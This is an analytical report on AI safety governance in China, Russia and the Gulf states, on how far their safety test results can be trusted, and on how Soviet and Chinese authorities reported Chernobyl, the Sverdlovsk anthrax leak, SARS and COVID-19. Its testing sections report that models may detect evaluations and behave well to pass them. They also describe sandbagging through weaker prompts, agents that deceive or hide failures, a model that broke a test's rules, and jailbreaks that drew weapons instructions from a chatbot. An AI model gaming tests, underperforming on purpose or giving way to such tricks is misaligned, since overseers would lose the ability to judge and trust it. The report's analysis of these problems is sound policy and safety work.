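Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, find that it discusses catastrophic risks in more depth than before, including terrorists using AI to obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. A new appendix on trustworthy AI lists human control first among its principles and says that people must keep the final decision at critical stages. It suggests circuit breakers and "one-click" control for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a Chinese commentary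 that the new version had brought existential risks into policy.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out in September and, like version 2.0, includes preventing loss of control among its main principles. Its preface warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that its speed and direction could exceed what humans can foresee or control.

Some of the evidence, including this sequence, suggests that the scientists may have persuaded the state. The first Framework's references to AI systems copying themselves and seeking power are close to the red lines that scientists had agreed on in Beijing that spring. The acknowledgments of version 2.0 list many of China's leading research laboratories, universities and testing bodies, so experts had a direct way to get their concerns into the text.

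The resemblance has other possible explanations. American companies and the British government had been writing about self-copying AI since 2023, and TC260's drafters could have drawn on that work instead of the Beijing statement. Version 2.0 also covers nearly thirty risks, so experts with different worries could each find their own concerns in it and claim some credit. AI also changed a great deal between versions. In May 2026 a speaker on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* attributed the change in Chinese thinking largely to the technology, and then to groups in China that had raised these issues and gained some attention from leaders.

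Experts' participation in drafting the Framework is well documented. It is plausible that the International Dialogues caused the change in its wording on loss of control, but the evidence is mostly timing and similar language. Drafts showing who proposed the wording would help settle the question, but outsiders haven't seen any.

There is even less evidence that these experts influence the top leaders. The Politburo held a study session on AI in April 2025, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Singer and colleagues take this as a sign that CnAISDA's experts may be influencing the leadership. But the lecturer at that session was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not one of CnAISDA's listed founders. His lecture may have drawn on the work of CnAISDA's experts,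 or the leaders may have reached the same view without it.

The Framework isn't binding. It matters because of the standards that follow from it, which have been slower to address extreme risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* noted that the first national standards on AI security, which TC260 completed in 2025, focused on current harms. TC260's later guidelines on AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly.

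### Who has authority in Beijing

Suppose engineers at Shanghai AI Laboratory learn that a company's unreleased model can write computer worms that existing defences do not stop. They would want to tell someone who could delay the launch, but it is not obvious who that is.

The CAC seems the best candidate, because companies must register generative AI services with it and submit security assessments before offering them to the public. But its main concern has always been the content AI systems produce, and its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. The industry ministry sets technical standards and has CAICT's testers, but it also wants the company to succeed. The NDRC plans investment and data centres, and the science ministry funds research. The Ministry of Public Security can investigate cybercrime, but the company hasn't committed any. The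 Ministry of State Security and the army would certainly be interested in the worms, but they might want to use them as well as prevent them.

Asia Society's study of the US-China talks concludes that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". The CAC and the police have authority but don't specialise in frontier models, while Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT have testers but can't give orders. According to the study, Washington has a similar gap. An executive order of June 2026 invites American developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release, but participation is voluntary and the tests concentrate on cyberattacks.

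Two members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group that runs China, split much of the responsibility for AI. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has responsibilities for internet control and national security, and Ding Xuexiang oversees science and technology policy. A warning from the Cyberspace Administration of China could reach Xi quickly through Cai, who sits on the party commission above it. A warning from a research laboratory would probably take longer, and would have to pass through people responsible for making China a leader in AI.

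This division also shows in China's diplomacy. The foreign ministry's department for North America led the 2024 talks with the United States in Geneva, and its arms control department led the first AI dialogue with Britain a year later. In September 2026 the economic vice-premier, He Lifeng, met the American treasury secretary. Neither He nor the two departments run an organisation that can test a model.

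Triolo has since suggested that the question of where China's safety institute is "may have been the wrong one all along", because Beijing often spreads responsibility for strategic technologies across overlapping bodies. Testers who answer to different ministries could catch problems that a single institute would miss or bury. But someone has to collect and act on their results, and it is unclear who does.

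The security services may fill the gap. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for China to quickly set up a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). His ministry could certainly get access to a company's models, but it is also China's main foreign intelligence agency, so other governments would learn little from its tests and would have good reason to keep its testers away from their own models.

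### Real concern, diplomacy or political control

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Official documents have used it more often for public order and social stability than for the risk of AI systems escaping human control. People close to Chinese regulators told Graylin that in practice it still means security and control of information. A promise to make AI *anquan* may therefore refer to censorship, such as stopping a chatbot from discussing the Tiananmen protests.

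There are other reasons for scepticism. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) quotes an analyst, Hart, who says Beijing used the talks with the Biden administration mainly "to gather information about the United States". She says she would take China more seriously if it sent technical experts. Talking about safety also helps a country that wants a larger role in writing international rules. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and has 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy. Framework 3.0 warns about self-improving AI but calls promoting innovation the "first priority".

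Sheehan and Singer conclude that China's AI Safety Governance Framework is mainly for domestic use, because TC260 has been turning it into technical standards. China also aimed the Framework at its own bureaucrats, which would be odd for a purely diplomatic document. TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week, shortly before a meeting of the UN General Assembly at which China promoted a different AI initiative. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released") reports the launch of version 3.0 at the same annual event.

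MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many statements by Chinese officials and scientists about catastrophic risk. MIRI, an American research institute, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has a reason to interpret these statements optimistically. Most such statements also require nothing of the speaker. Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 went further than usual. Triolo thought it groundbreaking, and a leading AI safety researcher joked to Triolo that the safety passages "could have been written by me". Graylin, who attended the same conference, thought Chinese officials were unlikely to be receptive to proposals about loss of control, and would be more receptive to proposals about criminals and terrorists misusing AI.

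They may both be right, since Triolo spent much of his time with safety researchers and Graylin was describing companies and regulators. A desire for political control may also make the concern about AI more sincere. As Sheehan and Singer observe, an AI system that escaped human control would escape the party's control too. Leaders who have spent decades preventing the growth of independent centres of power would readily understand why this would be bad. The same desire for control would make them reluctant to tell foreigners that it had happened.

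Actions that require Beijing to give something up would be better evidence of its concern about AI safety than speeches. It could, for example, give a body like CnAISDA a budget and the right to inspect unreleased models, or delay a prestigious launch because of a failed test. The same standard applies to American and British leaders, who also praise AI safety in speeches and then worry about falling behind.

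### Russia

Russia has participated much less than China in international discussions of frontier risks. It did not attend the Bletchley summit, where China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed the final declaration. But *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that Russia is a founding member of the new organisation in Shanghai, so China may become its main route into these debates.

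Russian companies wrote about extreme risks from AI earlier than Chinese regulators did. In 2021 an alliance of businesses that includes the state-controlled bank Sberbank and the internet company Yandex adopted a code of AI ethics. One clause, on AI that repeatedly improves itself, encourages developers to cooperate in preventing threats from general-purpose, or "strong", AI and says that the state should control its use. But the code is voluntary and does not apply to military systems, which Russia's neighbours worry about most.

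The Russian government mostly uses the term "trusted" AI in its documents. President Putin revised the national AI strategy in February 2024 and added a definition that covers security, non-discrimination and avoiding harm to people. The Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, has run a state-supported research centre on trusted AI since 2021. Its work includes checking widely used foreign programming tools for flaws and producing safer versions. In 2024 it formed a consortium on AI security with Russia's Academy of Cryptography and a national centre for digital cryptography.

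These are serious technical institutions, and their work matters for a country that runs its AI on other people's software. They focus mainly on hackers and hidden faults, and much less on what a very capable model might do by itself. It is unclear whether anyone outside the companies tests Russia's largest models for dangerous abilities, or whether Putin hears from people who could. Many AI researchers left the country after the invasion of Ukraine, and the treason cases against the Novosibirsk physicists give those who stayed reason to be careful about foreign contacts.

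### The Gulf states

The Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017, earlier than any other country, and published a charter in 2024 that calls for safety and human oversight. The country imports much of its expertise. Eric Xing, who runs the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, came from Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. G42, a company chaired by the president's brother, published a frontier safety framework in 2025 with advice from METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, and SaferAI, a French one.

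Abu Dhabi also relies on foreign suppliers. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and put its president, Brad Smith, on G42's board. The companies also signed an agreement on security and responsible use that they developed with the American and Emirati governments. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment to keep its access to American technology. This dependence lets the United States set conditions for AI in Abu Dhabi that it could not impose on China.

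In Saudi Arabia, the Saudi Data and AI Authority both promotes AI and sets the rules for it. Its ethics principles sort AI systems into four levels of risk, much as the European Union does, but compliance is largely voluntary. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the authority's board. He also chairs Humain, the AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched in 2025 and that buys its chips from American firms such as Nvidia. An official at the authority who wanted to stop a Humain product would be asking the chairman to act against a company he also chairs.

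Foreign experts in such a system may keep quiet to protect a contract, as many of the consultants Jones interviewed did. Foreign suppliers are in a stronger position, since a Gulf government can replace an adviser more easily than a data centre full of American chips. But Microsoft has invested in G42, and a supplier that wants to sell more chips to Humain has little reason to look for problems.

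## Can other countries trust the safety tests these states report?

A foreign government can't use a safety test result until it knows what the test measured, even if nobody falsified the result. For example, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) requires a safety assessment of every chatbot offered to the public. Chinese officials could truthfully tell a foreign government that the country's leading chatbots have all passed a safety test, but much of that test concerns what a chatbot says about Chinese politics.

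### What the compulsory assessment measures

The national standard for the assessment took effect in November 2025. According to Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and censorship, it lists 31 risks and requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least monthly. The list begins with violations of "core socialist values", which include undermining national unity, though it also covers risks that would worry regulators anywhere, such as discrimination. One of the bodies that drafted the standard also helped write a set of sample questions, in which advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as an attack on national unity.

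TC260, the committee behind the standard, had set out a scoring system in a 2024 document. Testers ask the chatbot at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. To stop companies from passing by refusing everything, it may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of permitted questions, including some about China's political system and history.

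A chatbot can thus pass after giving 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. That may be tolerable for rude remarks, but one accurate answer about how to spread a dangerous virus could be too many. An early draft of TC260's document mentioned long-term risks such as deception by AI and the production of biological weapons. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese bodies that resemble Western AI safety institutes, notes that the first draft of the national standard left these risks out.

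The political part of the assessment is probably the most reliable. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that CAC officials were questioning models themselves, so a company that exaggerated its model's political obedience would risk being caught. Colville asked three approved models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek replied only with statements about the government's good work, while Alibaba's suggested some programmes.

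All of this counts as testing for *anquan* (safety or security). In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies pledged to test their models for *anquan*, and some Western analysts took this as a sign that Chinese developers shared their worries about catastrophic risks. Colville notes that ten of the signatories also contributed to the standard with the political questions, so the companies may well have meant *anquan* to cover both catastrophic risks and political content.

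American tests have political content too. When CAISI, the American government's testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, it counted censorship as a fault. A model that gives Beijing's account of Taiwan could therefore do well on a Chinese test and badly on an American one. Negotiators could avoid this problem by naming the abilities they want tested, such as breaking into a computer network, instead of using the word "safety".

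### Chinese tests of dangerous abilities

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, runs a testing platform called Fangsheng. It checks models' answers for violent content, gender bias, "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* considers the last two a possible sign of concern about loss of control. But these checks are a poor measure of that risk, since an AI agent could copy itself to another server without ever having asked for rights. One reason companies take part is that a good score helps them win customers, so companies that expect a bad score have a reason not to.

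Shanghai AI Laboratory has done more demanding work. Its question set SALAD-Bench covers biological, chemical and cyber weapons, but mainly measures whether a model will help with harmful requests. In July 2025 the laboratory published a report on what Chinese and American models could do in seven areas, including cyberattacks, manipulation of people and copying themselves. For each area it set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line at which developers should suspend work. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. Most crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and the laboratory said it could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

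That was a fairly candid admission from a government-backed laboratory that builds its own models. Later tests of Chinese models show that the reassuring result on cyberattacks is now badly out of date.

Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, began publishing its own risk ratings in November 2025. The first set covered 50 models from 15 companies in China, the United States and Europe. A model gets a worse rating if it combines dangerous abilities with weak safeguards. Rating models from several countries on the same tests makes favouritism easier to spot.

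The developers themselves publish much less. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, searched for safety results from nine leading Chinese developers for *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier* (2026). According to a summary by the Russian news site SecurityLab, only nine of the 857 releases (1.1%) between 2021 and mid-September 2026 had safety results published at launch. Another 16 got them later, after a median of 42 days. For 813 releases, SemiAnalysis found no safety results. Only three of the nine launch documents covered cyberattacks or biological risks.

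The count leaves out tests that developers ran but did not publish. It also counts a small update the same as a flagship model, and SecurityLab's summary gives no comparable figure for American companies. Chinese developers have broken no rule by not reporting results, because China does not yet require them to test frontier models for dangerous abilities.

### What foreign testers found

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the leading American models (CAISI, 2026). Judging by DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI had committed to its set of nine tests before testing the model, and two of them used questions that were not public.

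| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (translating software into other programming languages) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

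DeepSeek's report left out the last three tests. But CAISI reran GPQA-Diamond and got the same result as DeepSeek, so DeepSeek had not invented its scores. DeepSeek may have chosen tests on which its model did well, or its training may have prepared the model better for well-known public tests than for unfamiliar ones.

DeepSeek wanted its model to look capable. Under an agreement that restricted dangerous models, a developer would want its model to look weak, at least in tests of hacking, and this is easy to do. When CAISI gave mathematics problems to GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai, the model scored 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. A company could likewise use a worse prompt to lower a hacking score, and still report the score accurately.

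CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also describes tests of the model's hacking ability and safeguards, for which Z.ai had published no results. CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which have no stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, but less often than other Chinese models.

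CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards never stopped it from trying. A real company would be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no defenders.

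In August, Z.ai itself warned that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay.

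Outside testers confirmed that GLM-5.3 was dangerous. In Anthropic's tests, it built working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks and refused none. Japan's AI Safety Institute judged it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) ("Chinese open AI GLM-5.3 has more than twice its predecessor's ability with attack code, finds AI safety body"). The American government put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems in hacking, while Epoch AI, an American research group, estimated six to seven months in Barry's *Open-weight AI models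 are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Most of these testers have an interest in the result. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Anthropic's paper *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time and never worked on Claude. This finding favours Anthropic's product and its decision to restrict Mythos. Irregular also tests models for American laboratories. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers controls on chip exports to China, and its parent agency, NIST, says President Trump has told it to collaborate with American developers. Z.ai has an interest too, because a warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises the model.

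The findings about GLM-5.3's abilities are still fairly reliable, because anyone who doubts them can download the model and repeat the tests. Comparisons of safeguards are less fair, because CAISI tested American models with their developers' filters but ran GLM-5.2 without any filters that Z.ai may use on its own service.

### What open weights leave hidden

Open weights have let many testers besides CAISI evaluate Chinese models. By September 2026, Reuters had found at least 20 studies and evaluations documenting deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models.

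Chinese leaders can also read these studies. If Z.ai never checked how well GLM-5.2 could hack, or checked and told nobody, officials in Beijing could still find out from an American government website. Foreign testers of published models therefore give rulers independent information that they often lack at home, as long as somebody is willing to show a Chinese leader an American report.

Outside tests of released models come late, however. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights, and nobody can take back copies that people have already downloaded. Outsiders also can't test unreleased models. Only the training records would show whether engineers had abandoned a training run because the model had started deceiving them, or whether the developer had trained a later model on the questions in a safety test.

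Outsiders can test the safeguards on a company's own website, but the company can see their questions, block the testers or change its filters overnight. Anyone who runs the model on their own servers can leave the filters out and train the model to stop refusing.

China's openness also depends on its companies' choices. Alibaba released its Qwen3-Max model in 2025 without the weights, and other companies could do the same once their models become valuable enough. The United Arab Emirates has published open-weight Falcon models, and Russia's Sberbank has published the weights of some versions of GigaChat. Foreign testers could test these models as they test Chinese ones, but have paid them much less attention, probably because they are less capable.

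### How selective reporting weakens a result

Suppose half of all models are safe. Safe models pass a certain test 90% of the time, and unsafe ones pass it 30% of the time. If a developer runs the test once and reports a pass, the chance that its model is safe is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%.

If the developer instead runs three independent tests of this kind and reports only the best result, a safe model has a 99.9% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.1³), and an unsafe model has about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³). Although the developer has said nothing false, the reported pass now raises confidence that the model is safe from 50% to only about 60%.

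| Tests run | What the developer reports | Chance that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| One | A pass | 75% |
| Three | Only the best result, a pass | 60% |
| Ten | Only the best result, a pass | 51% |
| Three | All results: two passes and a failure | 56% |
| Three | All results: three passes | 96% |

A foreign government that doesn't know how many tests the developer ran can't tell which of the table's first three rows applies. Even cryptographic proof that the developer ran the test it reported would not reveal the tests it left out. The simplest remedy is to make developers name their tests in advance and publish every result, much as CAISI committed itself to its tests of DeepSeek. Real tests are rarely independent, so a developer that repeats similar ones will usually gain less from selective reporting than the table suggests.

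If every developer had to test, a missing result would suggest that a model was unsafe. If each developer in the example ran one test and published only passes, a model with no published result would have a 12.5% chance of being safe. But about 95% of Chinese releases have no published results, so a missing result is very weak evidence about any one of them.

A model can also undermine a test by itself. In October 2026, the Russian agency RIA Novosti reported, Chinese scientists warned that safety tests become doubtful when a model has information about how its results will affect the training of later versions. If unsafe models detected the test and behaved well enough to pass it 80% of the time, a single honestly reported pass would raise confidence that a model is safe only to 53%. A score can also mislead when a model breaks the rules of the test. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 got correct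 answers by reproducing computer code from memory after testers had told it not to.

### Ignorance, silence and falsehood

A developer that has not reported a danger may lack the skill to find it, may know about it and keep quiet, or may publish something untrue. The evidence on Chinese AI companies points mainly to a lack of disclosure.

The leading laboratories seem to have enough expertise to test their own models. Z.ai, for example, recognised GLM-5.3's hacking ability before foreign testers published anything about it. The officials who receive test results may have less expertise, because the compulsory assessment gives them far more practice in spotting forbidden speech than in judging whether a model can hack into a bank.

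There is little evidence that AI companies in these states have reported false results. CAISI reproduced the results it checked from Z.ai and DeepSeek. But these were scores on public tests, where a lie would be easy to expose. Like autocracies reporting their GDP, AI companies might be less honest about results that nobody else can check.

DeepSeek's claim that a separate "risk control system" had solved the problem of its model's weak safeguards does look doubtful. According to the company's own technical papers, users could trick the model out of those safeguards up to three times as often as they could equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. Colville then tried a well-known trick on DeepSeek's website, where the risk control system was presumably running, and within minutes obtained instructions for making fentanyl and several weapons, as he describes in another article for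 the China Media Project. A handful of attempts can't establish a failure rate, but his results are hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's claim.

The lack of published test results doesn't show what the Chinese government knows. Z.ai may have tested GLM-5.2 for hacking ability and told the CAC the results in private, leaving only outsiders uninformed. If Z.ai never ran such tests, a Chinese diplomat could truthfully have said that the government knew of no danger.

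### Do American companies report more honestly?

American companies disclose more, though not always accurately. In its 186-page risk report of August 2026, Anthropic admitted that a gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gave Anthropic credit for revealing alarming facts it could have withheld, assuming it had not left out the worst ones.

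Anthropic's August report said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). After getting access to internal data, METR, an American evaluation organisation, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration.

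This doesn't prove that Anthropic lied. The speed of research differs from the speed at which models improve, and METR was describing the situation in October. Anthropic may also have misjudged itself. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that spring and pointed out that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys. It also said that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

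Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help others to accelerate. METR's earlier pilot assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, handled secrecy better. It came with a statement that the companies had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report said so. An agreement could require the same statement from any outside inspector. METR relies on the companies for access, which gives it a reason to be tactful, but it published its criticism of Anthropic.

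Chinese officials also have to take American reports on trust more than American officials do Chinese ones, because nobody can lawfully download Claude or OpenAI's best models, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its services in China. A Chinese official who relied on Anthropic's August report would have underestimated how fast the company was speeding up, and would have learned of the error only because METR published its disagreement. No outside organisation appears to have published a comparable review of a Chinese company's internal evidence, so it is impossible to say whether DeepSeek and Z.ai judge their own models more or less accurately than Anthropic does.

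## What did these states report when accidents happened in other fields?

Outsiders know of few serious AI accidents in any country, so the best evidence on how nondemocratic states report disasters comes from other technologies. Governments have often had reason to tell their neighbours about dangerous and embarrassing incidents at reactors, weapons laboratories, hospitals and airlines.

### Chernobyl, April 1986

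On 26 April 1986, an explosion destroyed the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine during a turbine test. Most of the available radiation meters could not measure above about 3.6 roentgens an hour, and managers reported figures close to that to their superiors. The true level beside the ruined reactor was thousands of times higher. The plant's civil defence chief had a better meter and told the director about much higher readings, but the director didn't believe them or pass them on.

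Soviet leaders in Moscow were badly informed for less than a day. A government commission arrived that evening, and on the afternoon of 27 April it evacuated the nearby city of Pripyat, home to almost 50,000 people. The leaders still did not tell the rest of the country or its neighbours about the accident.

On the morning of 28 April 1986, a worker set off a radiation alarm at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant, more than 1,000 kilometres from Chernobyl. Engineers first suspected their own reactors, then found the same radioactive particles outdoors and worked out that the wind had brought them from the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked whether there had been an accident. Soviet officials said they knew of none, and some of them may have been telling the truth. At nine that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion, a Soviet newsreader read a statement about the accident that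 was a few sentences long.

Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. A country that joins must promptly tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and any state that might be affected about an accident that could spread dangerous amounts of radioactivity across a border. It must report the time and place of the accident and the likely amount of radioactivity released. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, and the convention sets no penalty for failing to report an accident.

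### What Soviet experts told Vienna

In late August 1986, a Soviet delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov described the Chernobyl accident to hundreds of foreign experts at the IAEA in Vienna. The delegation was franker than most of them had expected. Its report acknowledged a weakness in the reactor's design, as the Los Angeles Times reported two days before the meeting in *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. The reactor's cooling water absorbed some of the neutrons that kept the reaction going. When the water boiled, the steam absorbed fewer, so the reaction could speed up, produce more heat and boil more water.

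The delegation still put most of the blame on the operators. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Legasov held that only flagrant violations of the safety rules could have turned the design's drawbacks into a disaster. INSAG, an expert group that advises the head of the IAEA, based its 1986 report on this account.

The delegation had left out a second defect, in the control rods. Each rod had a neutron-absorbing section with a length of graphite hanging below it. When operators raised a rod fully, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. In an emergency shutdown the rod dropped, and the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the emergency system could briefly speed up the reaction there before slowing it. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully.

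Soviet engineers had discovered this effect at a plant in Lithuania in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants about it and said he would correct it, but made no changes. INSAG's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which replaced the 1986 account of the causes, calls it "reprehensible" that people had known about the defect for so long without removing it. INSAG also withdrew or revised several accusations against the operators.

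| What INSAG wrote in 1986 | What INSAG wrote in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Rules forbade running the reactor for long below 700 megawatts | There was no such rule, though there should have been |
| Operators broke the rules by switching off the emergency cooling | The chief engineer could authorise this and had done so |
| Operators blocked a shutdown signal that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required them to block it at low power, and the signal might itself have destroyed the reactor |
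| Operators left too few control rods in the core | They did, but this was more dangerous than INSAG had realised, and for different reasons |

The rule requiring a minimum number of control rods in the core was introduced after an accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975. Operators thought it was meant to keep power evenly distributed. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the reactor's documentation never mentioned that the emergency system could increase power instead of shutting the reactor down if too few rods were in the core.

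The IAEA describes INSAG's 1992 report on Chernobyl as shifting the emphasis from the operators' actions to the faulty design of the control rods and safety systems. INSAG still faulted the operators for running the test at far less power than planned and for changing the procedure on the spot when they could have stopped.

Outsiders found the omission partly because the delegation had supplied so much data, including the positions of the rods and the distribution of power in the core just before the accident. Some foreign analysts who modelled these conditions couldn't reproduce the surge the delegation had described, so they looked for another cause and proposed the rods. INSAG had found the original explanation plausible and hadn't tried to come up with alternatives. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rods' effect at a conference in 1987.

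Soviet leaders knew about the design flaws by the time of the Vienna meeting. The historian Serhii Plokhy describes a Politburo meeting in July 1986 where they discussed them. The official announcement afterward blamed the operators. In 1987 a court sentenced the plant's director and two senior engineers to ten years in prison. Two later commissions of Soviet experts, working when the country was much freer, provided much of the evidence for the 1992 correction.

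### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk, 1979

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The laboratory was part of a secret biological weapons programme that broke a treaty the Soviet Union had signed. At least 66 people died. Officials said the victims had eaten infected meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. The doctors who treated the patients did not know where the disease had come from.

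Rumours reached the émigré press within months. When the United States asked Moscow for an explanation in March 1980, the Soviet government repeated the story about meat. In 1988 it sent doctors to present the story, with autopsy evidence, to American scientists, and the biologist Matthew Meselson was among those who found it plausible.

Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had meanwhile hidden tissue samples and notes showing that the victims had breathed in the spores. In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's party chief at the time of the accident, said the military had been responsible. Meselson and colleagues then went to the city and asked families where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. Nearly all had been in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres downwind from the laboratory. Farm animals had died along the same line up to 50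 kilometres away.

### SARS and the first weeks of COVID-19

The first known patient with SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, fell ill in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. In late January 2003, experts sent the provincial health bureau a top-secret report on the outbreak. According to the political scientist Yanzhong Huang, nobody authorized to open it was available for three days. Chinese rules treated an outbreak as a state secret until the health ministry announced it.

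On 10 February, messages about panic in Guangdong reached the World Health Organization (WHO) and an international mailing list for disease experts. The next day the province announced 305 cases and five deaths and said the outbreak was under control. Later that month, an infected doctor from Guangdong stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

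China's health minister said on 3 April 2003 that Beijing had seen 12 cases of SARS. Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, knew of about 60 in one military hospital. He wrote to two television stations, which did nothing, but *Time* magazine published his account. Military hospitals did not report to the civilian health authorities, so the minister may not have known the true total. On 20 April the government dismissed the minister and Beijing's mayor, and raised the city's count from 37 to 339.

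Until 2007, the international rules covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Under the new rules, which WHO members adopted in 2005, a government must tell the WHO about any event that might become an international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The WHO can also act on reports from doctors, journalists or other governments and ask the country concerned to confirm them, and the country has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the country won't cooperate, the WHO can share what it knows with others, but it can't impose fines, and it needs the country's permission to send inspectors.

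China also built an online system through which hospitals could report unusual cases directly to Beijing. In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan began to see patients with an unexplained pneumonia. The *New York Times* found that hospitals deferred to local health officials, who kept cases out of the system. National health officials first learned of the outbreak on 30 December, when somebody leaked two of the city's internal notices online. The WHO's office in China found out the next day from an announcement on a city website. It asked for confirmation on 1 January and received an answer on 3 January.

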